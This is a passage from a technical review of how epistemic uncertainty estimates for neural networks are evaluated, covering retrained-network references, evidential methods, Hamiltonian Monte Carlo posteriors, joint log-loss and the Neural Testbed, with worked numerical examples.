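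By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior for a large dataset has nearly the same width as the spread of estimates over repeated datasets, provided that the model can represent the truth and satisfies some regularity conditions. Neural networks generally violate these conditions. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer gives different weights but identical predictions, so no amount of data can determine a unique set of weights. The posterior and the spread over repeated datasets can therefore differ for a neural network, even with a lot of data.

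### Retraining on fresh datasets

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, define the reference distribution for an input x as

q_N(θ | x) = probability that training on a random dataset of size N gives the prediction θ at x

To estimate it, one draws many datasets of size N from the same source, trains the same kind of network on each, and records every network's prediction at x. One then measures how far these predictions are from the tested method's second-order distribution, for which Jürgens and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance. For two equally long lists of probabilities, this means sorting both and averaging the absolute differences between values of the same rank. Suppose four retrained networks predict 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, while the tested method gives equal weight to 0.74, 0.75,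 0.75 and 0.76. The differences are 0.14, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.14, so the distance is 0.095. Both lists average 0.75, but the tested method is far too confident because its values are much less spread out than the retrained networks' predictions.

They chose this reference because an evidential network extends an ordinary one. Its spread should express how uncertain the ordinary network's prediction is, and that prediction is random because it depends on random training data. They call the approach pragmatic and do not regard the reference as the true epistemic uncertainty, since it depends on the architecture, the loss and the training algorithm. A fair comparison keeps these the same for the retrained networks and the tested method.

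### Evidential networks

The earlier comparison of ambiguous and clear scans showed that losses on single labels fail in two ways. A loss on the average prediction does not determine the spread of the second-order distribution, and a loss averaged over that distribution lets a flexible enough network shrink the spread to zero.

Jürgens and colleagues extend this analysis beyond class labels and find the same two problems for numerical predictions. For counts, such as a patient's yearly visits to a doctor, a loss on the average prediction does determine the spread. However, it selects the spread that best fits the scatter of the counts, which is unrelated to how little data the network has seen.

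Most evidential methods add a penalty, or regulariser, that pulls the second-order distribution towards a flat one. Jürgens and colleagues show that this is equivalent to fixing the sum of the epistemic uncertainties over all training inputs. They call this sum an "uncertainty budget", and its size depends on the penalty's strength, λ, which the user chooses. They also prove that for any source of data, there is some value of λ and some input for which the resulting distribution differs from the reference distribution. This does not rule out that a well-chosen λ comes close.

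A simulation by Jürgens and colleagues gives some evidence on that point. The training inputs were between 0 and 0.5, and the true probability of the label varied smoothly between 0.5 and 0.9. They trained small networks on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples and estimated the reference distribution from 100 retrainings. Without a penalty, the averaged loss gave a distribution close to a single point, consistent with the theorem. With a penalty, the distribution was wider but still differed substantially from the reference, especially for inputs between 0.5 and 1, where there were no training data. The Wasserstein distance stayed relatively high for all six values of λ they tried, from 0 to 0.5.

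They also trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples from different random starts. With the loss on the average prediction, the estimated parameters varied widely between runs. With the averaged loss, the parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data, so the reported uncertainty depended on when training stopped. Adding a penalty made the estimates more stable under both losses, which is its main practical benefit.

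Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, work out exactly what many of these methods learn. For class labels, the best possible output is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters

1 + (true probability of the class) / λ

The number of training examples does not appear in this formula. For the blurred photograph from earlier, which shows a cat with probability 0.7, a network with unlimited training data should report an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.611 nats and an epistemic uncertainty of zero. The formula gives these values instead:

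| Penalty strength λ | Average prediction for "cat" | Aleatoric estimate (nats) | Epistemic estimate (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.545 | 0.140 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.597 | 0.040 |
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.609 | 0.005 |

The user's choice of λ therefore determines both estimates. The formula assumes that training finds the best solution, which may not happen in practice, so Shen and colleagues also trained evidential networks on increasing amounts of real data. Accuracy improved, but the average epistemic uncertainty hardly changed.

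They propose a remedy inspired by the reference distribution. They train several ordinary networks on random subsets of the training data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This network's epistemic uncertainty does fall as the amount of training data grows. Prediction still takes only one run of one network, but the method requires training several networks, and evidential methods were attractive partly because they took little compute to train.

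Jürgens and colleagues concede that a spread of the wrong size may still rank inputs usefully, and a ranking is enough to detect unfamiliar inputs. But a clinic that refers patients when the estimated benefit exceeds a threshold, as in the simulation by Ciosek and colleagues, needs more than a ranking.

### Bias, data and random starts

The spread of retrained networks covers only part of a model's error. Jiménez and colleagues divide the expected squared error of a numerical prediction into noise, squared bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the truth and the average prediction of many retrained networks, and variance is the scatter of the networks around that average. The variance has two sources, the random start of each training run and the choice of training examples:

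total variance = (variance over random starts, averaged over datasets) + (variance over datasets of the average prediction)

Many methods count a network's bias as noise in the data. A network that predicts a number usually outputs a mean and a variance, and training adjusts the variance to match the squared distance between the observations and the predicted mean. Suppose the true noise has a variance of 0.01, but the predicted mean is off by 0.3 because regularisation smooths out a sharp bend in the curve. The best-fitting variance is then 0.01 + 0.3² = 0.10, so nine-tenths of the reported noise is the network's error. If every member of an ensemble makes the same error, the members agree, so the epistemic estimate is zero.

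Jiménez and colleagues tested a deep ensemble on artificial data from a curve that was hard to learn but almost free of noise on the left, and simple but noisy on the right. On the left, the ensemble reported too much aleatoric uncertainty and too little epistemic uncertainty. With 500 training examples, its reported epistemic uncertainty, measured as variance, averaged 0.004, but its predictions were off by 0.10 on average, so the squared bias was at least 0.01, more than twice as large.

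A deep ensemble also leaves out one of the two sources of variance, the choice of training data. All its members train on the same data, so their predictions differ only because of their random starts. To measure the missing variance, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each from different starts. With 100 examples per dataset, the predictions of these 200 networks had an average variance of 0.041, while the estimate from a ten-member deep ensemble was 0.007. With 500 examples, the figures were 0.013 and 0.004.

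Real data rarely allow fresh sampling, but a very large dataset can be a substitute. Jiménez and colleagues divided about 1.2 million New York taxi trips into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each to predict the logarithm of the trip's duration. They compared the variance of these 500 networks with the epistemic estimates of methods trained on 1% of the data:

| Source of the variance | Average variance |
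|---|---|
| Retrained networks, total | 0.0129 |
| Retrained networks, random starts only | 0.0096 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.0083 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.0082 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.0106 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.0137 |

The deep ensemble's estimate is 86% of the variance from random starts but only 64% of the total, which supports the argument. The bootstrap ensemble's estimate is almost the same, although training its members on different resamples of the data should improve it. Jiménez and colleagues suggest treating all such estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty, but some methods can overestimate it. On the artificial data with 100 examples, the Laplace approximation gave a variance of 4.2, about 100 times that of the retrained networks.

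Whether the deep ensemble underestimates its uncertainty also depends on which prediction the estimate is for. The total of 0.0129 is the variance of a single retrained network, but people who use an ensemble use its average prediction, and averaging removes most of the variation from random starts. With ten members, the average prediction would have a variance of about 0.0033 from the data plus 0.0096/10 from the random starts, or 0.0043. The ensemble's estimate of 0.0083 is about twice that. The disagreement among its members mostly measures variation that averaging removes, and it misses the variation from the data, which averaging does not reduce. A close match between the estimate and the variance of the average prediction would therefore be partly luck, and neither number includes the bias.

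### Sampling from the exact posterior

The Bayesian reference requires no new datasets. Bayes' rule gives the posterior density of a set of weights w, given the data D, up to a constant:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) × p(w)

Here p(D | w) is the probability of the observed labels under those weights, and p(w) is the prior. Computing the constant would require summing this product over all possible settings of the weights, which is impossible for a network with thousands or millions of weights. Sampling methods avoid the constant because they only compare one set of weights with another.

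Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) does this by simulating a ball that rolls over a landscape. The ball's position stands for the weights, and the height of the landscape is minus the logarithm of the posterior density, so probable weights lie in the valleys. Each round has three steps:

1. The algorithm gives the ball a push of random strength and direction.
2. It follows the ball's path in many small steps. Each step requires the slope of the landscape, and therefore a pass through the whole training set.
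3. It accepts or rejects the ball's final position as the next sample. A real ball without friction would keep the same total energy, so any change in energy is an error caused by the finite step size. If the energy has risen by ΔH, the algorithm accepts the position with probability exp(−ΔH), which is 0.61 for a rise of 0.5. If the energy has not risen, it always accepts. After a rejection, it counts the old position again.

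As the run gets longer, the share of samples in each region of weights approaches that region's posterior probability. Stochastic-gradient variants need less computation because they estimate the slope from a small part of the data and usually skip the accept-or-reject step, but this biases their samples.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran full HMC on networks of practical design, using 512 of Google's TPU chips. For their main network, which classified CIFAR-10 photographs, they made three separate runs, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. Each sample took 70,248 steps, so the total computation was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the training data, whereas ordinary training takes perhaps a few hundred. They proposed HMC as a standard for judging methods that need less computation,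 not for everyday use.

A reference of this kind is useful only if the runs have converged, meaning that they no longer depend on their starting points and cover all the probable regions. Izmailov and colleagues checked this with a statistic called R-hat, which compares the variance of the pooled samples from all runs with the average variance within each run. If two runs each have a variance of 0.01 for some prediction but are centred on 0.4 and 0.6, the pooled variance is 0.02 and the ratio is 2. A value near 1 means that the runs agree. R-hat was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and for 98% when classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

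The weights themselves converged less well. Some had very large R-hat values, so the runs had clearly settled in different regions. This matters less than it seems because different weights can give the same predictions. The samples are the best available approximation to the exact posterior for a network of this size, but Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that no diagnostic can prove convergence, since most of the posterior probability could lie in a region that none of the runs found.

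### How close cheaper methods come

Izmailov and colleagues compared several methods with HMC by averaging each method's predictions and comparing that average with HMC's on two measures. Agreement is the share of test images for which both averages have the same most probable label. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If one average gives 0.7 to cat and 0.3 to dog, and the other gives 0.9 to cat and 0.1 to dog, the total variation is 0.2. Variational inference, one of the methods compared, approximates the posterior with a simple distribution, here an independent bell curve for each weight. The last column gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test images with blur, noise and other corruptions.

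| Method | Agreement with HMC | Total variation | Accuracy | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC (one run compared with the other two) | 94.0% | 0.074 | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Best stochastic-gradient method | 92.7% | 0.099 | 89.6% | 76.4% |
| Simplest stochastic-gradient method | 91.5% | 0.110 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 86.5% | 75.4% |
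| Single network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 83.4% | 71.0% |

Even separate HMC runs differ a little, so the first row shows how closely another method could be expected to match HMC. Deep ensembles come about as close as the simplest stochastic-gradient method, although many researchers regard ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. They come clearly closer than variational inference, which was designed to approximate the posterior. The paper's text states that ensembles beat the simplest stochastic-gradient method on total variation for the clean images, but in its own figures the ensembles are slightly further from HMC (0.115 against 0.110).

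Both measures compare only average predictions, so, like ordinary calibration checks, they do not measure how much an ensemble's members disagree. The table therefore shows how well each method reproduces the posterior's average predictions, but not its epistemic uncertainty. The HMC samples could also be used to test the latter, since they include the spread of the posterior's predictions.

The proxy tasks gave mixed results for HMC. When Izmailov and colleagues used the probability of the most likely label to detect photographs from other datasets, HMC had an AUROC of 0.857 on CIFAR-100, which contains other everyday objects, and 0.881 on house numbers. The deep ensemble had 0.853 on both. But on corrupted versions of familiar images, HMC was less accurate than every other method in the table, including a single network. The best stochastic-gradient method was also less accurate there than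 the simplest one, although it was closer to HMC.

A likely explanation is that clean training images provide no information about weights that respond only to patterns such as noise. Those weights keep the random values that the prior allows, and corrupted images activate them. Ordinary training tends to shrink such weights or leave them near their small starting values. Whatever the cause, the result shows that a method can come closer to the exact posterior and still give worse predictions, although researchers often treat the two properties as one.

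### The 2021 competition and later samplers

The same group's HMC samples became the standard for a competition at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The competition site describes the contest as the first opportunity to measure how faithful approximate methods are (NeurIPS, 2021). Teams had to reproduce HMC's predictions on CIFAR-10 and, in an extended track, also on medical images and numerical data with gaps. Thomas Möllenhoff of RIKEN-AIP, a Japanese research centre, led the winning team (RIKEN-AIP, 2021).

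*Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022), the organisers' report, reports that there were hundreds of submissions and that all the winning entries were multi-modal. They covered several separate regions of probable weights instead of placing one bell curve around a single solution. This fits the table above, where a deep ensemble, whose members end up in different regions, came closer to HMC than variational inference did. The organisers released the HMC samples and the scoring program, so researchers can still use them to test new methods.

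Sampling has since become much faster. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, argue that once training has found a good starting point, sampling takes about as long as ordinary training, down from 10 or 100 times as long. They list successful uses on image networks with 11 to 73 million weights and on the fine-tuning of a language model. For example, with an 11-million-weight network on CIFAR-10, a sampler had a better average log score than a deep ensemble (−0.26 against −0.30; higher is better).

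These faster samplers cannot serve as an exact reference because they usually skip the accept-or-reject step, which would reject almost every candidate in large networks. Sommer and Rügamer argue that the resulting error is smaller than the errors from a poor starting point or too few samples. They may well be right, but the results they list compare prediction quality, not distance from the exact posterior. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) points out that many approximations predict better than more faithful versions of the posterior, so good predictions are weak evidence that a sampler is close to the exact posterior.

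Another open question is how many separate runs a reliable reference needs. Sommer and Rügamer note that computing limits restricted the 2021 study to a few runs, and that later work puts more emphasis on running many in parallel. However, in one example in *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), combining ten HMC runs from different starting points did not considerably improve accuracy or coverage over a single run. Izmailov and colleagues similarly found that two or three runs were only slightly better than one for the same amount of computation. More runs would still make it less likely that all of them had missed an important region.

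Short HMC runs can be badly misleading. When Jiménez and colleagues compared HMC with retrained networks on the taxi data, HMC gave a variance of 0.115, about nine times the total for the retrained networks. On the artificial data with 100 examples, the ratio was about 50, which they attribute to HMC's failure to learn the underlying curve. Their taxi run had only 70 samples, and they discarded the first ten, so it probably had not converged. The comparison therefore doesn't show how far the exact posterior is from the spread of retrained networks. Nobody seems to have measured that difference for a large network.

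### Bias, priors and wrong models

The strongest objection to the reference distribution is that a method can match it by reporting no uncertainty about errors that recur in every retrained network. If a network is regularised so heavily that it outputs 0.5 for every input, retraining never changes the output. The reference distribution then has no spread, and a method that reports zero epistemic uncertainty matches it perfectly, even though the regret is 0.37 nats when the true probability is 0.9. Because the reference distribution depends on the training recipe, changing the recipe can also change the "correct" amount of epistemic uncertainty when the data stay the same.

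The spread among retrained models also depends on the size of their datasets. Each taxi network was trained on about 12,000 trips, so their spread shows how much a model trained on that many trips varies. A model trained on all 1.2 million trips would vary less, but measuring how much less would require many more datasets of that size. Retraining is therefore better suited to comparing methods than to checking a particular model before it is used.

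An exact posterior avoids these difficulties because the only data it depends on are the data at hand, but it also depends on the prior and the model. If the truth is a curve and the model allows only straight lines, the posterior narrows to the best-fitting line as the data grow, even though that line is still wrong. Neural networks are flexible enough to make this less of a problem, although they can still misrepresent the noise.

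A poor prior can do as much harm when data are scarce. In the earlier example, someone estimates an event's probability from ten trials with a Beta(2, 2) prior. If the true probability is 0.01, the 95% posterior interval never contains it, even though the Bayesian calculation is exact. The interval starts at about 0.02 if the event never occurs, and higher if it does. The 95% coverage is guaranteed only on average over true probabilities drawn from the prior. Haußmann and colleagues make this point in general terms, and add that approximating the posterior can introduce further errors that do not disappear with more data.

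Researchers disagree about how serious a problem the choice of prior is for neural networks. Jiménez and colleagues consider the choice quite arbitrary in large networks. Izmailov and colleagues found that it made little difference. On the film reviews, three differently shaped priors gave accuracies of 86.6%, 86.3% and 86.9%. But all three gave each weight an independent distribution centred on zero, so they were fairly similar, and the comparison covered only average predictions. The poor results on corrupted images suggest that the prior matters more for inputs unlike the training data, where people most need an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

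Izmailov and colleagues also examined earlier reports that Bayesian networks predicted better with a "cold" posterior, an artificially sharpened version of the exact one. They traced most of this effect to data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly altered copies of each image, which the usual Bayesian formula does not account for. The effect had seemed to count against the standard prior, because it would be odd if the prior and the model were right. Without augmentation, the ordinary posterior did well, and on the film reviews it had the best accuracy and log score of all the versions they tried.

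Bias can be measured if the truth is known. Particle physicists do this with what they call multiclosure tests, which Haußmann and colleagues describe. They choose a physical law, generate many artificial datasets from it and repeat the whole analysis on each. Instead of comparing the fitted predictions only with one another, they compare them with the law. If the errors are independent, the test reduces to

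ratio = average of (prediction − truth)² / reported variance

A ratio of mean squared error to reported variance near 1 means that the reported uncertainty has the right size, and a larger ratio means that it is too small. Suppose retrained models scatter with a variance of 0.01, the method reports exactly 0.01, and all the predictions are also shifted by 0.3 from the true values. The method matches the reference distribution, but the ratio is (0.01 + 0.09)/0.01 = 10. The test works equally well for a Bayesian method, because it needs only the method's predictions and reported variances. It assumes that the artificial law resembles the real one, and it cannot detect errors that arise only with real data.

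## Joint predictions for several inputs

Suppose a hospital gives two patients a new drug that works either for everyone or for no one, with equal probability. Each patient has a 0.5 chance of recovery, but either both recover or neither does. A second drug helps a random half of all patients. Each patient again has a 0.5 chance of recovery, but the two outcomes agree only half the time. A model that predicts one patient at a time outputs 0.5 for every patient on either drug, so its predictions do not distinguish ignorance about the drug from chance.

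A joint prediction does, because it gives a probability to each combination of outcomes:

| Outcome | Drug works for everyone or no one | Drug works by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both recover | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Only the first recovers | 0 | 0.25 |
| Only the second recovers | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither recovers | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The earlier tests with several labels for the same input rest on the same idea, but using different inputs also checks how the model's errors are related across inputs. Suppose two ensembles, each with two members, predict whether two patients will recover. In the first ensemble, one member predicts that both patients recover and the other predicts that neither does. In the second, one member predicts that only the first patient recovers and the other predicts that only the second does. For each patient alone, the two ensembles have the same second-order distribution, with half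 its mass at a recovery probability of 0 and half at 1. But the first ensemble implies that the patients always have the same outcome, while the second implies that their outcomes always differ.

### Joint log-loss

Joint log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labels that occurred together:

joint log-loss = −log P(y₁, …, y_τ | x₁, …, x_τ)

Here τ is the number of inputs. An ordinary network treats the labels as independent, so P is the product of its separate predictions. For an ensemble, P is the product of each member's predictions, averaged over the members.

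For the drug that works for everyone or no one, the correct joint prediction for two patients has a loss of 1 bit, while a prediction that treats the patients as independent has a loss of 2 bits. With ten patients, the losses are 1 bit and 10 bits. The gap grows because joint log-loss equals the total loss from predicting the patients one at a time and updating after each outcome. The correct prediction has a loss of 1 bit on the first patient and no loss on the other nine, because the first outcome reveals theirs.

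In *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference, Active Learning*, Kirsch, Kossen and Gal (2022) conclude that ordinary log-loss is the right measure for a model that stays fixed after training, and joint log-loss for one that keeps learning from new labels.

### Why some decisions need joint predictions

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a service that recommends two films to a new user. The user has one of two tastes, each equally likely, and the service wants the user to enjoy at least one of the films.

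| Film | Chance that taste A enjoys it | Chance that taste B enjoys it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Films 3 and 4 have the highest averages, but there is a 13.5% chance that the user enjoys neither. The user is almost certain to enjoy at least one of films 1 and 2, but a model that treated the films as independent would predict only a 75% chance of this.

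Joint predictions matter even more when one decision provides information for the next. Suppose 99 slot machines each pay out half the time, and a hundredth pays out either always or never, with equal probability. The best plan is to try the hundredth machine first and switch only if it doesn't pay. In the long run this earns an average of 0.75 per turn. Predictions for single turns give all 100 machines the same value of 0.5, so they provide no reason to try the hundredth first, and a player who chooses at random needs 100 turns on average to reach it.

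Wen and colleagues also prove a general bound for decisions whose reward is between 0 and 1 and depends on τ labels. Choosing the action that looks best under the model's joint prediction loses at most √(2d) in expected reward, where d is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact Bayesian joint prediction to the model's. If d is 0.02 nats, the loss is at most 0.2. If d is above 0.5 nats, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 1, the largest possible loss.

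For repeated choices among K options, they analyse a version of Thompson sampling. This method draws one possible set of payoffs from the model's beliefs at each turn and picks the option that is best under it. Over T turns, the average loss of reward per turn, compared with always choosing the best option, is at most

√(K ln K / 2T) + K/√(2τ) + √(2ε)

where ε is the error in jointly predicting τ future outcomes of every option. The first term disappears with time, but the second does not. With ten options, it falls to 0.1 only when τ reaches 5,000. The theorem therefore supports the principle that good joint predictions lead to good decisions, but says little about tests that use only a few inputs.

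### The Neural Testbed

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark that uses artificial data to test joint predictions. A program creates a neural network with random weights and two hidden layers of 50 units each. The program draws inputs with two features from a normal distribution, uses the network to compute the probability of each of two labels for every input, and draws a label from those probabilities. The benchmark repeats this for three levels of noise and for training sets of 1 to 1,000 examples.

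The tested method sees only the training examples. Because the true probabilities are known, its score is its average log-loss regret, either on one input or on ten inputs predicted jointly. Osband and colleagues tuned seven methods on a combination of the two scores:

| Method | Expected calibration error | Regret, one input | Regret, ten inputs jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
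| Deep ensemble | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic-gradient sampling | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

A hypermodel is a network that turns random numbers into the weights of another network. A prior function is a fixed random network added to each member of an ensemble, and training adjusts the rest of the member so that the sum fits the data. Where there are no data, the random part remains, so the members disagree. Each member's deviation is similar at neighbouring inputs.

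The methods are almost tied on single inputs, but on ten inputs the last three are clearly better, and the deep ensemble hardly improves on a single network. This result qualifies the finding by Izmailov and colleagues that deep ensembles come fairly close to the exact Bayesian posterior, since they compared only average predictions for single inputs. The small differences among the first four methods mean little. A single network's joint regret should be exactly ten times its regret on one input, or 1.29, but the published value is 1.367, presumably because of sampling error.

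Stochastic-gradient sampling had the best score but needed orders of magnitude more computation than its closest competitors. Prior functions helped mainly when there were few training examples.

Osband and colleagues then tested whether these scores predict the quality of decisions. They generated problems with 1,000 possible actions, each described by 50 features, and used a random network to set the probability that each action yields a reward. They chose actions by Thompson sampling, using each method's uncertainty estimates in turn, but left out stochastic-gradient sampling because of the computation it requires. After 50,000 turns, the total reward a method had lost was highly correlated with its joint score but not significantly correlated with its single-input score.

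The narrow range of single-input scores limits that comparison. Excluding stochastic-gradient sampling, the scores in the table range only from 0.128 to 0.130, so they could hardly correlate with anything. The experiment shows that joint scores separated methods that looked equal on single inputs, but not that large differences in single-input accuracy would be irrelevant to decisions. The decision problems also came from the same kind of random network as the benchmark, although the joint rankings stayed similar when the researchers changed the generating network's width and activation function.

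### Choosing related inputs

Joint log-loss differs from ordinary log-loss only if the label of one input gives information about the label of another. This is rare for random inputs when there are many features. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a bag of coins, each with its own unknown bias. If the bag holds 10,000 coins and each of ten tosses uses a coin drawn at random, the chance that any coin appears twice is about 0.45%. The test therefore almost never penalizes a model that wrongly treats repeated tosses of one coin as independent.

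The same problem affects smooth functions. In a simple logistic regression with five or more features, the scores of the optimal predictor and one that always outputs 0.5 differed by less than a factor of two, even with 10,000 random inputs. On a version of the Neural Testbed with 100 features, the methods ranked the same on joint scores for ten random inputs as on single-input scores.

Their remedy, dyadic sampling, draws two random inputs and fills a batch of ten with copies of them, each with a freshly drawn label. To see why one repeated input would not be enough, suppose each input is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Two tosses of the same coin agree two-thirds of the time, while tosses of two different coins agree half the time. A model that assumes all coins share one unknown bias predicts two-thirds in both cases, so its error appears only when the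 batch contains different coins. With 100 features, dyadic sampling again separated the methods, in much the same order as the original benchmark.

Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020) had found the same problem with numerical predictions in *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*. Joint likelihood on random batches mostly reflected the quality of the individual predictions. They replaced every model's means and variances with those of a common reference model, so that the models differed only in the correlations they predicted between inputs. They also scored the models on batches of strongly correlated inputs.

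On eight real datasets, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had the best average rank, closely followed by a deep ensemble. Dropout was the worst overall, although it did well on single inputs. The ensemble did poorly on the Neural Testbed, however, so a method's quality on joint predictions evidently depends on the problem. The Testbed's smaller training sets may explain part of the discrepancy, as may the difference between predicting numbers and predicting labels.

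### Epistemic neural networks

An ensemble makes joint predictions by averaging over its members, which takes a lot of computation when the networks are large. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) defines a broader class of models that take a random number or list of numbers, z, alongside the input. The joint prediction is the product of the model's probabilities for the separate inputs, all computed with the same z, averaged over values of z. In a deep ensemble, z is the member's number.

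"Epistemic Neural Networks" introduces the epinet, a small network attached to a larger, ordinary one. The epinet takes a random index z and the large network's internal features as input, and its output is added to the large network's output. It has a trainable part and a fixed random prior function. The large network runs only once per input, even when the epinet runs with many values of z.

On the Neural Testbed, an epinet gave better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, using a model less than twice the size of one ensemble member. On ImageNet, Osband and colleagues added epinets to trained image networks without changing those networks. Classification error and ordinary log-loss hardly changed, but joint log-loss under dyadic sampling was far lower than a 100-member ensemble's.

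The linearised Laplace approximation did much worse than a single network or a deep ensemble. It approximates a trained network as a linear function of its weights near their trained values, so that a bell-shaped distribution over the weights gives a joint distribution over outputs. Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization*, tested two versions on seven Testbed problems. The versions scored 0.57 and 0.64, compared with 0.39 for a single network and 0.38 for a deep ensemble, on a scale where lower is better and always predicting equal probabilities scores 1. All four methods were about 91.5% accurate.

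Yet the same approximation matched or beat a standard Gaussian process on three Bayesian optimisation problems. Bayesian optimisation searches for the minimum of a function by choosing which points to evaluate, usually when each evaluation takes a lot of time or resources. This result does not refute the link between joint scores and decisions, because those experiments involved numerical predictions and did not include the single network or the ensemble. Kristiadi and colleagues describe the Testbed results as preliminary and could not explain them.

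### Real labels

Joint scores on real data seem to agree with those on the Testbed's artificial data. Osband and colleagues applied dyadic sampling to ten real datasets, including iris flowers, credit records and small photographs. The seven methods were again about equal on single inputs but differed widely on joint predictions. Their joint scores correlated at 0.94 with those on the Testbed. All ten datasets were simple enough for a network with two hidden layers.

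This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because real datasets usually have one label per input. When dyadic sampling copies a photograph five times, it has to copy the label too. Suppose the photograph is ambiguous between two labels. A model that correctly treats the five labels as independent, each with a probability of 0.5, has a loss of 5 bits, while a model that wrongly treats them as always identical has a loss of 1 bit. The test therefore gives better scores to models that represent aleatoric uncertainty as epistemic. The effect should be small where nearly all labels are unambiguous, but it could account for some of the epinet's advantage on ImageNet.

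Osband and colleagues recognise a related weakness, that a model could "cheat" by exploiting the exact repetition of images. They repeated the test with randomly cropped and flipped copies and got similar results. Cropping and flipping make the copies harder to recognise, but each copy still has the same label as the original image.

Real data also provide few independent cases of the shared uncertainty that joint predictions are meant to capture. A thousand patients who take the same drug provide only one case of uncertainty about whether it works. If the drug works, a model that was certain of success scores better than one that correctly gave it even odds. To check those odds, a researcher would need many comparable drugs, each with several patients. Researchers can generate as many cases as they need with an artificial benchmark, but its random networks may not resemble real problems.

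Kirsch and colleagues propose the more practical test of updating a model with its joint predictions and comparing the result with retraining. They trained dropout networks on handwritten digits and drew 10,000 random versions of each. To update on five new labelled digits, they gave more weight to the versions that had predicted those labels well. When the digits were chosen to be informative, updating lowered accuracy by an average of 5.7 percentage points, while retraining on the same digits raised it by 2.0. When the digits were chosen at random, updating left accuracy unchanged and retraining raised it by 1.8 points. Updating probably did worse than retraining because few of the sampled versions fitted the surprising labels, so the updated prediction relied on a handful of them. An ensemble of ten networks might run out of suitable members even sooner.

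### Language models

A language model can make joint predictions without an ensemble, because it can learn from examples in its prompt. In *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* (2025), the model predicts the first label, then the second with the first input and label in the prompt, and so on. The joint prediction is the product of these probabilities. The paper uses it to find plausible answers to a set of unlabelled questions, not to test uncertainty.

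The same formula could test methods such as the one in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025), which splits a model's uncertainty about one input into aleatoric and epistemic parts. If a model's uncertainty about the first patient's recovery is entirely epistemic and concerns only whether the drug works, adding that patient's outcome to the prompt should move its prediction for the second patient close to 0 or 1. The product may depend on the order of the inputs, which cannot happen with a consistent joint distribution, so a tester should try several orders.

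A ProbabilityBench experiment comes close to testing joint predictions. In it, GPT-5.6 Luna's peer-review forecasts got worse when it was given more examples. Joint log-loss is the sum of the losses on each paper, with each prediction made given the outcomes of the earlier papers, so Luna's joint predictions for a long series of papers would probably have been better if it had ignored those outcomes.

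## What OOD detection shows about an uncertainty estimate

OOD detection doesn't need the extra labels and retraining that most direct tests require. A tester computes the uncertainty estimate for familiar and unfamiliar inputs and measures how well the estimate separates the two. The usual measure is AUROC, which here is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher estimate than a random familiar one.

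This result bears on the quality of the estimate because a model knows little about unfamiliar inputs, and a good epistemic estimate is high where the model knows little. A good estimate should therefore be higher on unfamiliar inputs. Hofman and colleagues describe an input from a distribution the model has never seen as the prototypical case of ignorance. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) goes further and treats strong detection as a sign that a method represents epistemic uncertainty well.

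That last step reverses the argument's direction. Even if good estimates lead to good detection, good detection is evidence for a good estimate only to the extent that bad estimates would usually fail the test. The conclusion can therefore be false when both premises are true.

### Where the argument works

The best case for the argument is a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that places its prior directly on functions instead of on weights. A kernel specifies how similar the outputs at two inputs should be. With the common RBF kernel, the similarity depends only on the distance between the inputs and falls quickly as they move apart. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, show that the epistemic variance at an input x then has the form

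variance at x = prior variance − weighted sum of the similarities between x and the training inputs

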